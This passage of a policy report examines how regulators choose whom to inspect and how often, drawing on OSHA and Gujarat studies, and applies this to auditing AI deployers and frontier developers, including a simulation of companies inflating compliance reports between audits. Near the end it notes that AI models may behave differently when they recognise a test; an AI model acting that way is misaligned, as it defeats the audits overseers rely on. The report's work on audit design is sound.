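*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat. The regulator had too few staff to make the minimum number of inspections required at each plant, and it chose its own targets. According to a summary of the same name from J-PAL, the research centre that supported the experiment, the sample was 960 highly polluting plants. The researchers randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections and 479 to carry on as before, and officials had no say in how the extra visits were allocated. Each plant in the first group was guaranteed a visit in the first quarter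 of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average.

The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected poor targeting, because the random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose.

To test this, they built a model in which the regulator gets an imperfect signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. They used the experiment to estimate how good the signal is and how strongly the regulator acts on it. By their estimates, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when the same number of inspections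 were assigned at random.

The threefold figure depends on the model, since the experiment did not directly compare the two methods of choosing plants. But the experiment did measure the disappointing result of the extra visits, and poor targeting is a plausible reason for it. Officials may also be reluctant to use the regulator's powers to close a plant or cut off its utilities against a moderate offender. If so, a random visit to a plant slightly over the limit would often lead to no action.

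Randomly assigned visits reduced injuries in the United States but achieved little in India, perhaps partly because the sites were drawn from different groups. SST chose at random among workplaces that had reported very high injury rates, while the Gujarat visits went to every plant in the treatment group, including those that officials would have left alone for good reason. A lottery is likely to do more good among sites that an agency already considers dangerous than among all the sites it regulates.

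The Indian study doesn't show that officials choose well in any absolute sense, either. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the regulator has poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would cut emissions. Nobody has tested officials' judgement against a model like the ones built for OSHA. The randomly assigned visits also allowed the researchers to estimate the value of discretion, just as the SST lottery allowed others to estimate the value of prediction.

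If a chosen visit achieves three times as much as a random one, moving a tenth of the visits to a lottery reduces the total benefit by about 7 percent (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, compared with 3). That loss seems reasonable in exchange for knowing whether the other 90 percent are going to the right places.

### Barlow's refusal and the need for a neutral plan

On 11 September 1975, an OSHA inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see its working areas. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no one had, and that the firm had turned up in OSHA's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant. The inspector had none, so Barlow refused to let him in.

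In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that OSHA needs a warrant or something equivalent to inspect a business if the owner objects, because the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches covers business premises. The majority feared that warrantless inspections gave officers in the field "almost unbridled discretion" over whom to search and when.

OSHA can get such a warrant without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how workers in different industries are spread across an area and how often the agency wants to inspect there. When the government applied to inspect Barlow's, it mentioned an inspection programme but didn't describe it or explain why Barlow's fell within it.

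A lottery among listed workplaces easily meets this standard, and so does a ranking by four-year injury count. A machine-learning score could probably meet it too, if the agency fixed the formula in advance and applied it to every site, because the officer would then have no discretion to abuse. The agency would still have to explain to a judge why the formula selected this business, which is harder with hundreds of decision trees than with an injury count. Letting officials choose sites at their discretion, as in Gujarat, fits the standard worst, unless they can point to specific evidence against the site.

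The warrant rule has exceptions. In a later case about stone quarries, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed inspections without a warrant under the federal mine safety law because federal regulation of mines was pervasive and regular. Few AI companies have been under such supervision for long, so an American regulator that wanted compulsory access to them should expect to need a neutral plan, for documents as well as office visits. In the Barlow's case, the Court also rejected OSHA's claim that it could inspect a broad range of a firm's documents without a warrant, and documents are a large part of what an AI auditor would want to see.

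Neutral selection also protects against misuse that may never reach a court, since most businesses consent to inspections. An agency head who resents a company for criticising the government could have it inspected three times in a year, and each visit would look like ordinary enforcement. If the agency publishes its selection rule and keeps a record of each draw, an outsider can check whether the company should have been selected. An official could still get around this by arranging for someone to file a complaint that triggers a visit.

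### The burden on workplaces chosen by prediction

An inspection takes up managers' time even if the officer finds nothing wrong. Under SST, the officer could tell them they were being inspected because their workplace had a relatively high injury rate. An employer might dislike that reason but could understand it and work to lower the rate.

Prediction makes it harder to explain to an employer why it was chosen. The models use some facts that an employer can't control, such as its region, the age of the business, and how long injured workers in its state must wait for compensation. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the "black box" nature of many such models raises concerns about transparency and fairness.

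Choosing sites by the predicted effect of a visit also sends inspectors to employers who are likely to cooperate and leaves the stubborn ones alone, even if their workers are in more danger. Employers who understood the rule would have a reason to ignore inspectors' advice, since a reputation for not responding would keep inspectors away. Choosing by predicted injuries avoids both problems and, on the evidence from SST, prevents as many injuries, or nearly as many.

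An agency can limit the burden on any one site. SST skipped workplaces that had had a full safety inspection in the previous two years, or three years from 2009. The agency can also reserve a share of inspections for firms drawn by lot. If the model flags many small family firms and officers keep finding that they comply, the agency can compare them with the randomly drawn firms to see whether the model flags them unfairly.

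For an agency with records like OSHA's, choosing targets by the number of injuries over several years looks like the best starting point. This method produces most of the gain from better targeting, employers can understand it, and a judge can check it. A more complicated model should replace it only if the model outperforms it on held-out data from inspections assigned by lottery.

### Choosing whom to audit without an injury record

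A regulator of AI deployers would start with much less data than OSHA, which could rank workplaces because it had years of injury reports. No comparable record exists of applicants wrongly rejected by screening software. The regulator could not train a model to predict such harm until somebody had measured it at a range of deployers, including some that nobody suspected.

Complaints are a poor basis for choosing which employers to audit, although Raji and colleagues found that they often prompt public inspections in other fields. Rejected applicants usually can't tell that software marked them down, let alone why. The employers with the most complaints may simply be the most open about using such software.

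The regulator therefore has a stronger reason than OSHA to choose by lot in its first rounds. Random audits would show how common each fault is and supply the first data for a predictive rule. The SST results suggest weighting the lottery toward sites where more people are at risk, and a regulator can ask deployers how many people their systems make decisions about. If screening software wrongly rejects 1 percent of applicants, correcting it spares 2,000 people at an employer with 200,000 applicants but only 20 at an employer with 2,000.

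The regulator should also be careful about judging its auditors by the share of audits that find something wrong. Conversable Economist describes how the US tax authority gives a lot of weight to how easy wrongdoing will be to prove, and so audits many low-income people who claim a tax credit, although it can recover little money from them. Auditing ten very rich taxpayers might turn up nothing in nine cases and $500,000 in the tenth. In AI, that measure would push auditors towards missing paperwork, which is easy to prove, and away from software that rejects the wrong people, which takes much longer to establish.

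## How often to inspect and how much warning to give

After choosing which firms to inspect, an agency has to decide how often to visit and whether to announce visits in advance. Both choices affect what firms do before and after an inspection.

### How large a fine would need to be

Suppose the stamping factory has a press without a guard. Let C be the cost of fitting a guard, minus what the factory would save through fewer injuries. Let p be the chance of an inspection and F the fine. An officer who finds the unguarded press fines the factory and makes it fit a guard.

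If the factory fits the guard now, it pays C. If it waits, it pays nothing unless an officer comes, in which case it pays C + F. Waiting therefore costs p(C + F) on average. A factory that cares only about money will comply in advance if

C ≤ p(C + F), which rearranges to F ≥ C(1 − p) / p.

| Chance of an inspection | Smallest fine that makes complying in advance worthwhile | Fine for a guard with a net cost of $2,000 |
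|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × C | $198,000 |
| 10% | 9 × C | $18,000 |
| 50% | 1 × C | $2,000 |

Watson's model leads to the same condition, but the ratio in the November 2025 draft's formula for the fine is upside down, as p / (1 − p). This appears to be a mistake, since it would let an agency that inspected less often set smaller fines.

The right value of p depends on how long the factory would benefit from not complying. Safety training costs money every year, so a factory that skips it this year risks only this year's chance of an inspection. A guard may last ten years. With a 1 percent chance of an inspection each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 9.6 percent, and the necessary fine falls from 99 to about 9.5 times the cost of the guard. (This ignores interest and the benefit of paying later.)

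Actual fines are far too small to meet this condition at most workplaces. OSHA and the states visit less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. According to Watson, the average fine is roughly $5,000, and only a tenth of fines exceed about $15,000. At a 1 percent chance of inspection, a $5,000 fine makes a repair worthwhile only if its net cost is no more than about $50. For a $15,000 fine, the limit is about $150. Over ten years, the limit for a $5,000 fine rises to about $530.

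Workplaces on OSHA's target lists had a much stronger incentive, but their managers had no reason to calculate it because OSHA didn't tell them they were listed. Li and Singleton found that 30 percent of workplaces above the cutoff for the primary list had a planned inspection in that round, and that an inspection raised the average penalty by $6,156. Those figures would have justified spending up to about $2,700 on repairs.

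### Why firms comply more than the formula predicts

In the studies covered by the Cochrane review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, compliance rates ranged from 40 to 75 percent, whereas hardly any firms would make a repair that cost more than it saved if they followed the formula.

Firms also tend to stay in compliance after a citation. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, followed manufacturing plants for ten years after OSHA cited them under any of 91 common standards. For the median standard, officers found the same violation again in 4 percent of later inspections. The figure was 7.6 percent for planned inspections by a specialist in the relevant field, who would be more likely to notice a repeat violation.

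The true rates are probably higher, because officers miss violations. In an earlier study, inspectors estimated that they would have spotted more than 80 percent of machine-guarding violations on a visit the day before a related accident, but only 20 to 50 percent of most other kinds. But even if the true rate were several times 7.6 percent, most plants would still be complying.

There are several plausible reasons:

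- **Safety often pays.** Mendeloff and colleagues list lower insurance premiums, lower staff turnover and less risk of lawsuits among the benefits to employers. When these exceed the cost of a repair, C is negative and no fine is necessary.
- **Dangerous workplaces face higher odds.** Complaints led to 31 percent of the federal inspections in manufacturing between 1992 and 2012. A manager who ignores an obvious hazard can't assume that the chance of a visit is 1 percent.
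- **A second offence can cost more.** OSHA can treat it as a repeat violation, and the employer can no longer plead ignorance.
- **Some managers want to follow the rules.** Mendeloff and colleagues cite a study in which nursing-home nurses emphasised their professional responsibility over money. They also wonder whether such a culture would develop if firms didn't believe that resistance was pointless.

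These reasons are weaker for the employer whose screening software marks down applicants for past illness. Fixing the software saves the employer little, and applicants can't complain about a fault they can't see. The formula may therefore describe such an employer better than it does a factory. If the fix costs $20,000 and a regulator audits 1 percent of deployers, the fine would have to be nearly $2 million. If the regulator audits 10 percent, a fine of $180,000 would be enough.

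### Inspecting offenders more often

An agency that can't raise its fines or hire more inspectors can still get more compliance by changing how it distributes its visits. Winston Harrington showed how in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), which tried to explain why firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators rarely fined them.

In Harrington's model, the agency divides firms into an ordinary group and a watch group, and inspects the watch group more often. A firm that fails an inspection in the ordinary group moves to the watch group. A firm that passes an inspection in the watch group can move back.

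In an invented case, inspectors make 100 visits a year among 1,200 factories. Complying costs each factory $3,000 a year in maintenance and training. A factory that fails an inspection pays a $6,000 fine plus that year's $3,000 compliance cost.

| | Ordinary group | Watch group |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | 1,000 | 200 |
| Chance of an inspection each year | 5% | 25% |
| Visits a year | 50 | 50 |
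| Cost of complying for a year | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Average cost of violating for a year | $450 | $2,250 |

If managers looked only one year ahead, violating would be cheaper in both groups. But a factory that keeps violating in the watch group stays there and pays an average of $2,250 a year indefinitely. If it complies, it spends an average of four years in the watch group at $3,000 a year, then returns to the ordinary group and violates for an average of 20 years at $450 a year. That comes to $21,000 over 24 years, or $875 a year, so factories in the watch group comply to get out.

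The two groups stay the same size because each year 50 factories in the ordinary group fail an inspection and move to the watch group, while 50 in the watch group pass one and move back. If the agency spread its 100 visits evenly, each factory would have an 8.3 percent chance of being inspected, and the fine would have to be $33,000 to make factories comply in advance. With a $6,000 fine, none would. Harrington's scheme gets 200 to comply with the same number of visits and the same $6,000 fine.

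The main weakness is that the other 1,000 factories go on breaking the rules, because the scheme deters only firms that an inspector has already caught. The agency could enlarge the watch group by making it harder to leave, but it would then need more visits, and factories would give up trying if leaving took too long. The scheme also depends on managers knowing which group they are in and caring about costs several years away.

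Texas's environmental regulator similarly inspects plants with bad records more often. SST did nearly the opposite, because its lists left out recently inspected workplaces. A factory that had just failed a full inspection could expect at least two years without an SST visit, though OSHA could still make a follow-up visit.

### How long the effect of an inspection lasts

SST's two-year rule made sense if one inspection keeps a workplace safer for at least two years. Evidence on this is thin because few studies could separate one year's effect from the next.

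The 9 percent that Johnson and colleagues estimated from the federal lottery is an average over five years. Separate results for each year would be hard to interpret because OSHA went on to inspect workplaces that the lottery had not selected, so results for the later years would partly compare workplaces inspected early with workplaces inspected late.

The California result is also an average, though the decline there seemed to last at least five years. The Pennsylvania estimate from Haviland and colleagues covers only the two years after an inspection, so it can't show when the effect ends.

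Li and Singleton provide the best evidence that the effect fades. They found a 20 percent drop that had disappeared by the following year, though their later estimates are imprecise.

The Cochrane review seems to contradict this, because it concludes that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not in the short term. The difference may be partly because several older studies compared workplaces inspected early in a year with those inspected late in the same year, which left only a few months for repairs to reduce injuries. The long-term conclusion is based on only two studies, one of which found a 23 percent fall in injuries.

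Schubert and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found about 5 percent lower odds of an accident at least three years after enforcement. The estimate is small but fairly precise, with an interval from 3 to 7 percent. The review covers the enforcement of laws in general, not only inspections.

Using violation records, Mendeloff and colleagues found that the chance of a repeat citation rose in the first few years, mostly in health inspections, but otherwise stayed fairly stable over the ten years. So cited hazards generally seem to stay fixed. But the same group had found earlier that total violations grow with the time since the last inspection. A factory may keep the guard on its press while new hazards appear elsewhere, for example when it buys another machine.

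### When to go back

The choice between returning to one factory and visiting another depends on how the benefit is spread over time. An average reduction of 9 percent over five years could come from a steady effect or from a large one that fades. These patterns are invented, but both have that average:

| Year after the inspection | Steady effect | Fading effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 20% |
| 2 | 9% | 12% |
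| 3 | 9% | 7% |
| 4 | 9% | 4% |
| 5 | 9% | 2% |
| Total | 45 points | 45 points |

Suppose an officer returns after two years and the second visit restarts the pattern. If the effect is steady, the factory would still have gained 27 points of benefit from the first visit alone, so the second adds only 18. If the effect fades, it would have gained 13 more from the first visit, so the second adds 32. A first visit to an equally dangerous factory would add 45 points in either case.

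The advantage of a new site is probably larger than this, because second visits seem to achieve less. Mendeloff and colleagues describe studies of manufacturing from 1972 to 1983 in which the second inspection of a plant found only about half as many violations as the first, and later inspections found little further improvement. A study covering 1972 to 2006 found a similar pattern. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, since OSHA was more likely to return to plants where it had found many violations.

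The direct evidence on frequency is also discouraging. The Cochrane review concludes that inspecting more often probably doesn't improve compliance. Schubert and colleagues describe research in which injury claims fell only at transport companies, not at manufacturers, and only in the second year, when the transport companies had had more than one inspection. In the study of mines, however, accidents fell when more frequent inspections accompanied higher penalties.

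For a dangerous workplace with an ordinary record, these results support a full planned inspection every two to five years, but they don't show which end of that range is better. An agency that still has dangerous workplaces it has never visited should lean towards five. Most agencies are in that position. Between August 2010 and September 2011, for example, OSHA inspected only 16 percent of the workplaces on its SST lists, according to Li and Singleton. At that rate, OSHA would need about seven years to finish one list.

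It makes sense to inspect a firm more often after it fails an inspection, partly for Harrington's reason and partly because the agency has a specific reason for concern. More frequent inspections may also make sense where conditions change quickly. Mendeloff and colleagues report that repeat inspections made much less difference to violations in construction than in woodworking.

Nobody appears to have tested how the interval between inspections affects injuries. The federal lottery provides no evidence on this because SST excluded recently inspected workplaces. An agency could test it by inspecting a group of factories, randomly assigning each a second visit after two or four years, and comparing the two groups' injuries over the whole period.

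### Unannounced visits

Deterrence requires firms to know roughly how likely an inspection is, but not when it will happen. Under SST, OSHA kept both secret. Factories couldn't tidy up before officers arrived, but because they didn't know the odds, OSHA gave up most of the deterrence that a 30 percent chance of an inspection might have produced.

Surprise matters most when an employer can hide a hazard quickly. A factory can refit a machine guard in an hour and remove it when the inspector leaves, but it can't install a ventilation system or train 200 workers overnight. Workers interviewed for studies in the Cochrane review doubted that inspections worked, partly because employers could fix violations temporarily to mislead the inspector.

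Air pollution monitoring provides some of the best evidence of what happens when people know the date of a check. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitors measure particle pollution only once every six days, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite data to show that air quality in the monitored areas was worse on the other five days.

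The average gap was small, a little under 2 percent, but it is hard to explain except as a response to the monitoring schedule, because weather and ordinary activity don't follow a six-day cycle. The gap was larger when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped bring pollution down on those days. The official readings therefore made the air look cleaner than it was.

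### When predictable checks work better

The economist Edward Lazear argued in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that announcing checks can work better than keeping them unpredictable. If a town has very few police officers and hides them at random, drivers may decide the risk is too low to worry about and speed everywhere. If the town announces which roads the police will watch, drivers will at least slow down on those roads. Secrecy works better when there are plenty of police or fines are high, because drivers then slow down everywhere.

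Under the deterrence formula, a firm complies in advance if its chance of being inspected, p, is at least C / (C + F), where C is the cost of the repair and F is the fine. Suppose 1,000 factories each need a $5,000 repair and the fine is $15,000. The smallest effective chance is 5,000 / 20,000, or 25 percent.

- **With 50 visits spread at random,** each factory faces a 5 percent chance. None complies in advance, and only the 50 that officers visit make the repair.
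- **With 50 visits concentrated on 200 named factories,** each of those faces a 25 percent chance, and all 200 comply in advance.
- **With 250 visits spread at random,** every factory faces a 25 percent chance and all 1,000 comply. Naming targets would only reassure the rest.

In the second case, the other 800 factories know they won't be inspected that year. The agency could name a different 200 each year and cover all 1,000 in five years. That would work for a machine guard, which stays on the press once the factory has paid for it. It would work far less well for training or maintenance, which a factory could neglect as soon as its year was over, much as pollution rises on unmonitored days.

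Real factories also have different repair costs, so a 5 percent chance of inspection would deter some of them. With a $15,000 fine, a factory could expect to save money by making any repair that costs less than about $790. The case for concentrating visits is therefore strongest when most repairs are expensive compared with the fine.

Lazear's argument is about which firms to check, and it doesn't justify announcing inspection dates. The agency in the example could name the 200 factories and still send its officers without warning.

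### A simulation of companies gaming AI audits

The EU already requires repeated checks on AI systems and online platforms. Its AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, and its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish regular reports and have independent audits every year. A company that reports every few months has many chances to adjust its reports to the auditor's schedule.

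*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this. The benchmark, a standard set of tests, runs for 12 rounds, each representing six months. In each round the company has a true compliance score between 0 and 1, and it reports a score to the regulator. When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true score and flags the report if the two scores differ by more than sampling error would explain.

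They tried several ways of cheating. In one, the company adds 0.05 to every report. In another, it knows which rounds the auditor will check, reports honestly in those and adds 0.05 in all the others. The table shows how many rounds passed before detection, averaged over 30 runs:

| Audit schedule | Company inflates every report | Company knows the dates and inflates only unaudited reports |
|---|---|---|
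| One audit, in the sixth round | 5.0 | Never detected |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never detected |
| Four random rounds, dates disclosed | 1.3 | Never detected |

Choosing audit dates at random didn't help if the company knew the dates in advance. When Burnat and Davidson kept them secret, the company could no longer tell which reports were safe to inflate. The auditor caught it after an average of 1.3 rounds if it inflated every report, and 2.1 if it guessed the dates and reported honestly on those. Either way, the auditor was certain to catch it within the 12 rounds. The audits still worked if the company knew that the auditor would check four random rounds, as long as it didn't know which four.

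Random audits look faster than regular ones in the table mostly because the regular schedule doesn't start until the third round. If it started in the first, it would immediately catch a company that inflates every report.

More frequent audits can also miss inflated results when a company reports on too few cases. In another test, the company based its reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The smaller sample raised the gap that the auditor would tolerate from about 0.03 to about 0.10, so an inflation of 0.05 passed every audit. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught the company at the first regular audit, though it would also flag an honest company that had few cases to report.

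A regulator can use the simulation to check the logic of an audit schedule, but not to predict how well it will work. Its detection times of 1.3 and 2.1 rounds shouldn't be used to set a budget. The model's assumptions produce much of the result. The auditor always learns the true score, and an inflation of 0.05 is enough to trigger a flag whenever the sample is full, so any audit of a dishonest round succeeds. The simulated company doesn't weigh costs against benefits or change its behaviour after being caught. Burnat and Davidson did not fit the model to data from real platforms or estimate how often companies cheat. The advice to keep audit dates secret is sound mainly because Zou found that real cities responded to a published calendar.

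Keeping audit dates secret probably matters more for software than for factories, because a company can change a system's settings in seconds and change them back after the audit. But software can also keep records that a factory press can't. An auditor could announce a visit weeks ahead, then pick several past days at random and ask for the system's decisions on those days. The company would have time to prepare its staff and documents, but it could pass only if the system had worked properly on days it couldn't have predicted. This works only if companies are required to keep complete logs and there is some way to detect changes to them.

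## Auditing the few companies that build the most capable models

OSHA has about 4,300 worksites for every inspector, so it has to choose which ones to visit. Perhaps a dozen companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator could audit every company each year and choose at random what to check inside each one.

### Why every developer should be audited

Suppose there are 12 developers and each needs a team of five auditors. Auditing all of them every year would take 60 people, while auditing six chosen at random would take 30. At $300,000 per auditor, random selection would save $9 million a year, but there would be a 50 percent chance that nobody audited the most dangerous company that year.

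Five auditors per company may be too few. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes in fields such as aviation and nuclear security. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated the market. All these conditions apply to frontier AI. The paper estimates that a public auditor in the US or EU might need hundreds of staff, though its authors call the figures rough. With 300 auditors, the lottery would save $45 million, still less than a large training run can cost.

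A lottery could in principle deter violations even at companies that aren't picked, but with a 50 percent chance of an audit, the fine would have to be at least as large as the cost of complying. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and delaying a major model by a month could easily cost a developer more than that. A fine also comes too late if the violation has already led to a catastrophe.

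### The case for auditing only the leaders

The regulator could instead put 30 auditors into each of the two leading companies, where new dangerous abilities will probably appear first. A team of 30 can read code, interview staff and repeat experiments, while a team of five would have to accept much of what the company says without checking it.

Good practice might also spread from the leaders. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when a safety practice attracts recruits to a company, its rivals become more interested in that practice, especially if the company is ahead. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, and so has a stake in this theory.

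The company with the best model may not have the worst safeguards. A company six months behind will soon have models with the abilities that worried the leader's auditors, possibly with fewer safety staff and weaker protection against theft. It would also know that it wouldn't be audited. Another company can take the lead within weeks, while a new audit team may need months to learn how a company works.

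A better compromise is to audit every company, but audit the leaders more thoroughly. With 60 auditors, the regulator could send 20 to each of the two leaders and two to each of the other ten companies.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose something similar, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **AAL-1** is roughly the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system.
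- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they depend less on the company's statements and can assess the company as a whole.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would let auditors take progressively less for granted. At AAL-4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

They think all frontier AI should start at AAL-1 and the few leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, and an auditor who finds nothing wrong at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can't rule out that the company hid something important.

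### How developers are selected now

Current rules mostly select developers by the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in arithmetic operations.

| | Who is covered | What triggers scrutiny | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and others that the European Commission designates | The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. It can test a model if these are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
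| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | A new model, a serious safety incident (report due within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and regular summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | A safety incident (report due within 72 hours) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
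| US framework of June 2026 | Companies that take part voluntarily | A new model, which the government may see up to 30 days before release | None |

None of these rules requires every large developer to undergo regular outside audits. California's law makes large developers publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but lets them use very few. The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it can appoint independent experts to test a model. An alert from its scientific panel can prompt such a test, so the EU system resembles OSHA's triggered inspections more than its planned ones.

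The American framework comes from an executive order of 2 June 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation among the order's stated goals. Fortune (2026) describes the framework as a voluntary collaboration with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and suggests that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving industry.

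The arrangement may be less voluntary than it sounds. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. If officials can hold back one company's model without publishing the criteria, companies can't tell whether they were chosen under a neutral plan or because of somebody's preference, which was Bill Barlow's complaint about OSHA.

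Six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making it binding. Even if it were binding, the signatories would be a poor sampling frame, because a developer could avoid audits by not signing.

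### Companies just below a threshold

The California law covers a developer that trains a model with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations but not one that uses 9 × 10²⁵, even though their models could be equally capable. As training methods improve, developers will need less computation to reach any given ability, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models. The revenue test has a similar gap, because a well-funded start-up can build a powerful model before it sells much.

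Workplaces didn't cluster below the cutoffs for OSHA's target lists, probably because OSHA kept the lists secret and usually changed the cutoffs each year. AI developers can read their thresholds in the statute, and they decide how long to train a model, so some may stop training just short of a threshold.

The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if it is comparably capable. To use that power well, the Commission has to know which models to look at. A lottery among companies makes sense here because the companies below the threshold are more numerous and, on average, less dangerous. Suppose 30 developers have trained models using between 10% and 100% of the threshold amount of compute. A regulator could draw six at random each year for a short audit that checks their training records and runs a standard set of capability tests.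 Any company whose model did as well as those of the fully audited developers would then be fully audited too.

### Random checks inside a company

A large developer may train thousands of experimental models a year, make hundreds of safety claims and keep billions of log entries. Even 20 auditors can examine only a small part of this material. If the company chooses that part, it will show them its best work.

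Auditors could draw at random from lists of models (including those that only employees use), training runs, safety claims, system logs, teams and past dates. For example, a developer might state in its safety report that a filter blocks 99 percent of requests for help with biological weapons. If the report contains 150 such claims, the auditors could draw 20 and ask for the evidence behind each. The company would need evidence for all 150, because it couldn't know which 20 the auditors would draw.

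The company should hand over the full list before the draw, and the auditors should ask for the evidence soon afterwards. Otherwise the company could drop an awkward item from the list or create missing evidence after the fact.

An incomplete list of training runs is a bigger danger, as it is for OSHA when employers don't file injury reports. Auditors can check the list against records of how the company used its chips. If the listed runs account for only 80 percent of the computing time, the company has to explain the other 20 percent.

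### How many checks are enough

Let *f* be the share of items that would fail a check. A single random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*. If the checks are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To have a chance *c* of finding at least one failure, the auditors need (1 − *f*)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − *c*, which gives

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

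| Share of items that would fail | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one failure, auditors need to check roughly 3 divided by *f* items at random, where *f* is the share of items that would fail. The size of the company hardly matters unless the list of items is short. If 10 items on a list of 200 would fail, the auditors need 51 checks, compared with 59 for a very long list with the same failure rate.

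If auditors check 59 log entries at random and find no failures, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent. The rate could still be 4 percent, which would mean 400 failures in a list of 10,000 entries.

The formula also assumes that a check always detects a failure. If it does so only half the time, the auditors have to replace *f* with *f* / 2, which raises the number of checks from 59 to 119. This is a serious concern in AI because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model recognises the test every time and avoids the failure, repeating the check will not reveal it.

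Random checks work well for problems that are common in a company, such as careless record-keeping or safety tests that staff routinely skip. A small random sample will probably miss one dangerous item among many. If one of 1,000 training runs produced a model that helps with weapons, auditors would have to check 950 runs to have a 95 percent chance of including it. To find rare problems like this, they need to look where the danger is most likely, such as the largest runs and the most capable models.

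### Mixing chance and suspicion

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose an audit that combines the two. They worry that AI now writes most of the code at leading developers, and that the people responsible no longer understand it. Auditors embedded in a company would pick a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and require the people who approved it to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, they would have to pause the work, and the company would have to hold back any release that depends on it, until they fixed the problem.

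Auditors may choose work because it is important or new, because automated measures suggest that no human reviewed it properly, or at random. Bodkin and colleagues want some choices to be random, or spread randomly across teams, so that the results show trends. Auditors can drop a case they picked on suspicion if it later looks low-risk, but they must audit every case they picked at random. They prepare without warning the staff and give them little notice before the meeting, so that people can't cram.

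The paper's budget of 17 audits a quarter gives a 99 percent chance of finding a failure if 25 percent of the work would fail, which is a very high rate. If only 5 percent would fail, the chance drops to 58 percent, and auditors would need a full year of audits to raise it to 97 percent. Bodkin and colleagues accept that random selection is too slow when failure rates are low, and that auditors then need warning signs to guide them.

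A hypothetical example shows how much warning signs can help. Suppose a company produces 1,000 pieces of research a quarter and auditors have time to check 40. Of the 100 pieces with warning signs, 20 percent would fail, compared with 2 percent of the other 900.

- **All 40 drawn at random** gives about a 79 percent chance of finding a failure.
- **Twenty from the flagged work and 20 from the rest** gives about 99 percent.
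- **All 40 from the flagged work** gives nearly 100 percent, but the auditors learn nothing about the other 900, where almost half of the failures are.

The even split is the best of the three, because it finds failures quickly and shows whether the warning signs still work.

Spreading random audits across teams helps when failures cluster. Suppose one of a company's ten equal-sized teams approves work it doesn't understand, and the others are careful. Auditing each team once is certain to find the bad one. Ten audits drawn at random from the whole company would miss it about a third of the time.

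Nobody appears to have tried comprehension audits on a large scale. Bodkin and colleagues found that human review comments per line of code have declined in leading open-source AI projects, which supports their worry but doesn't show that audits would restore understanding.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

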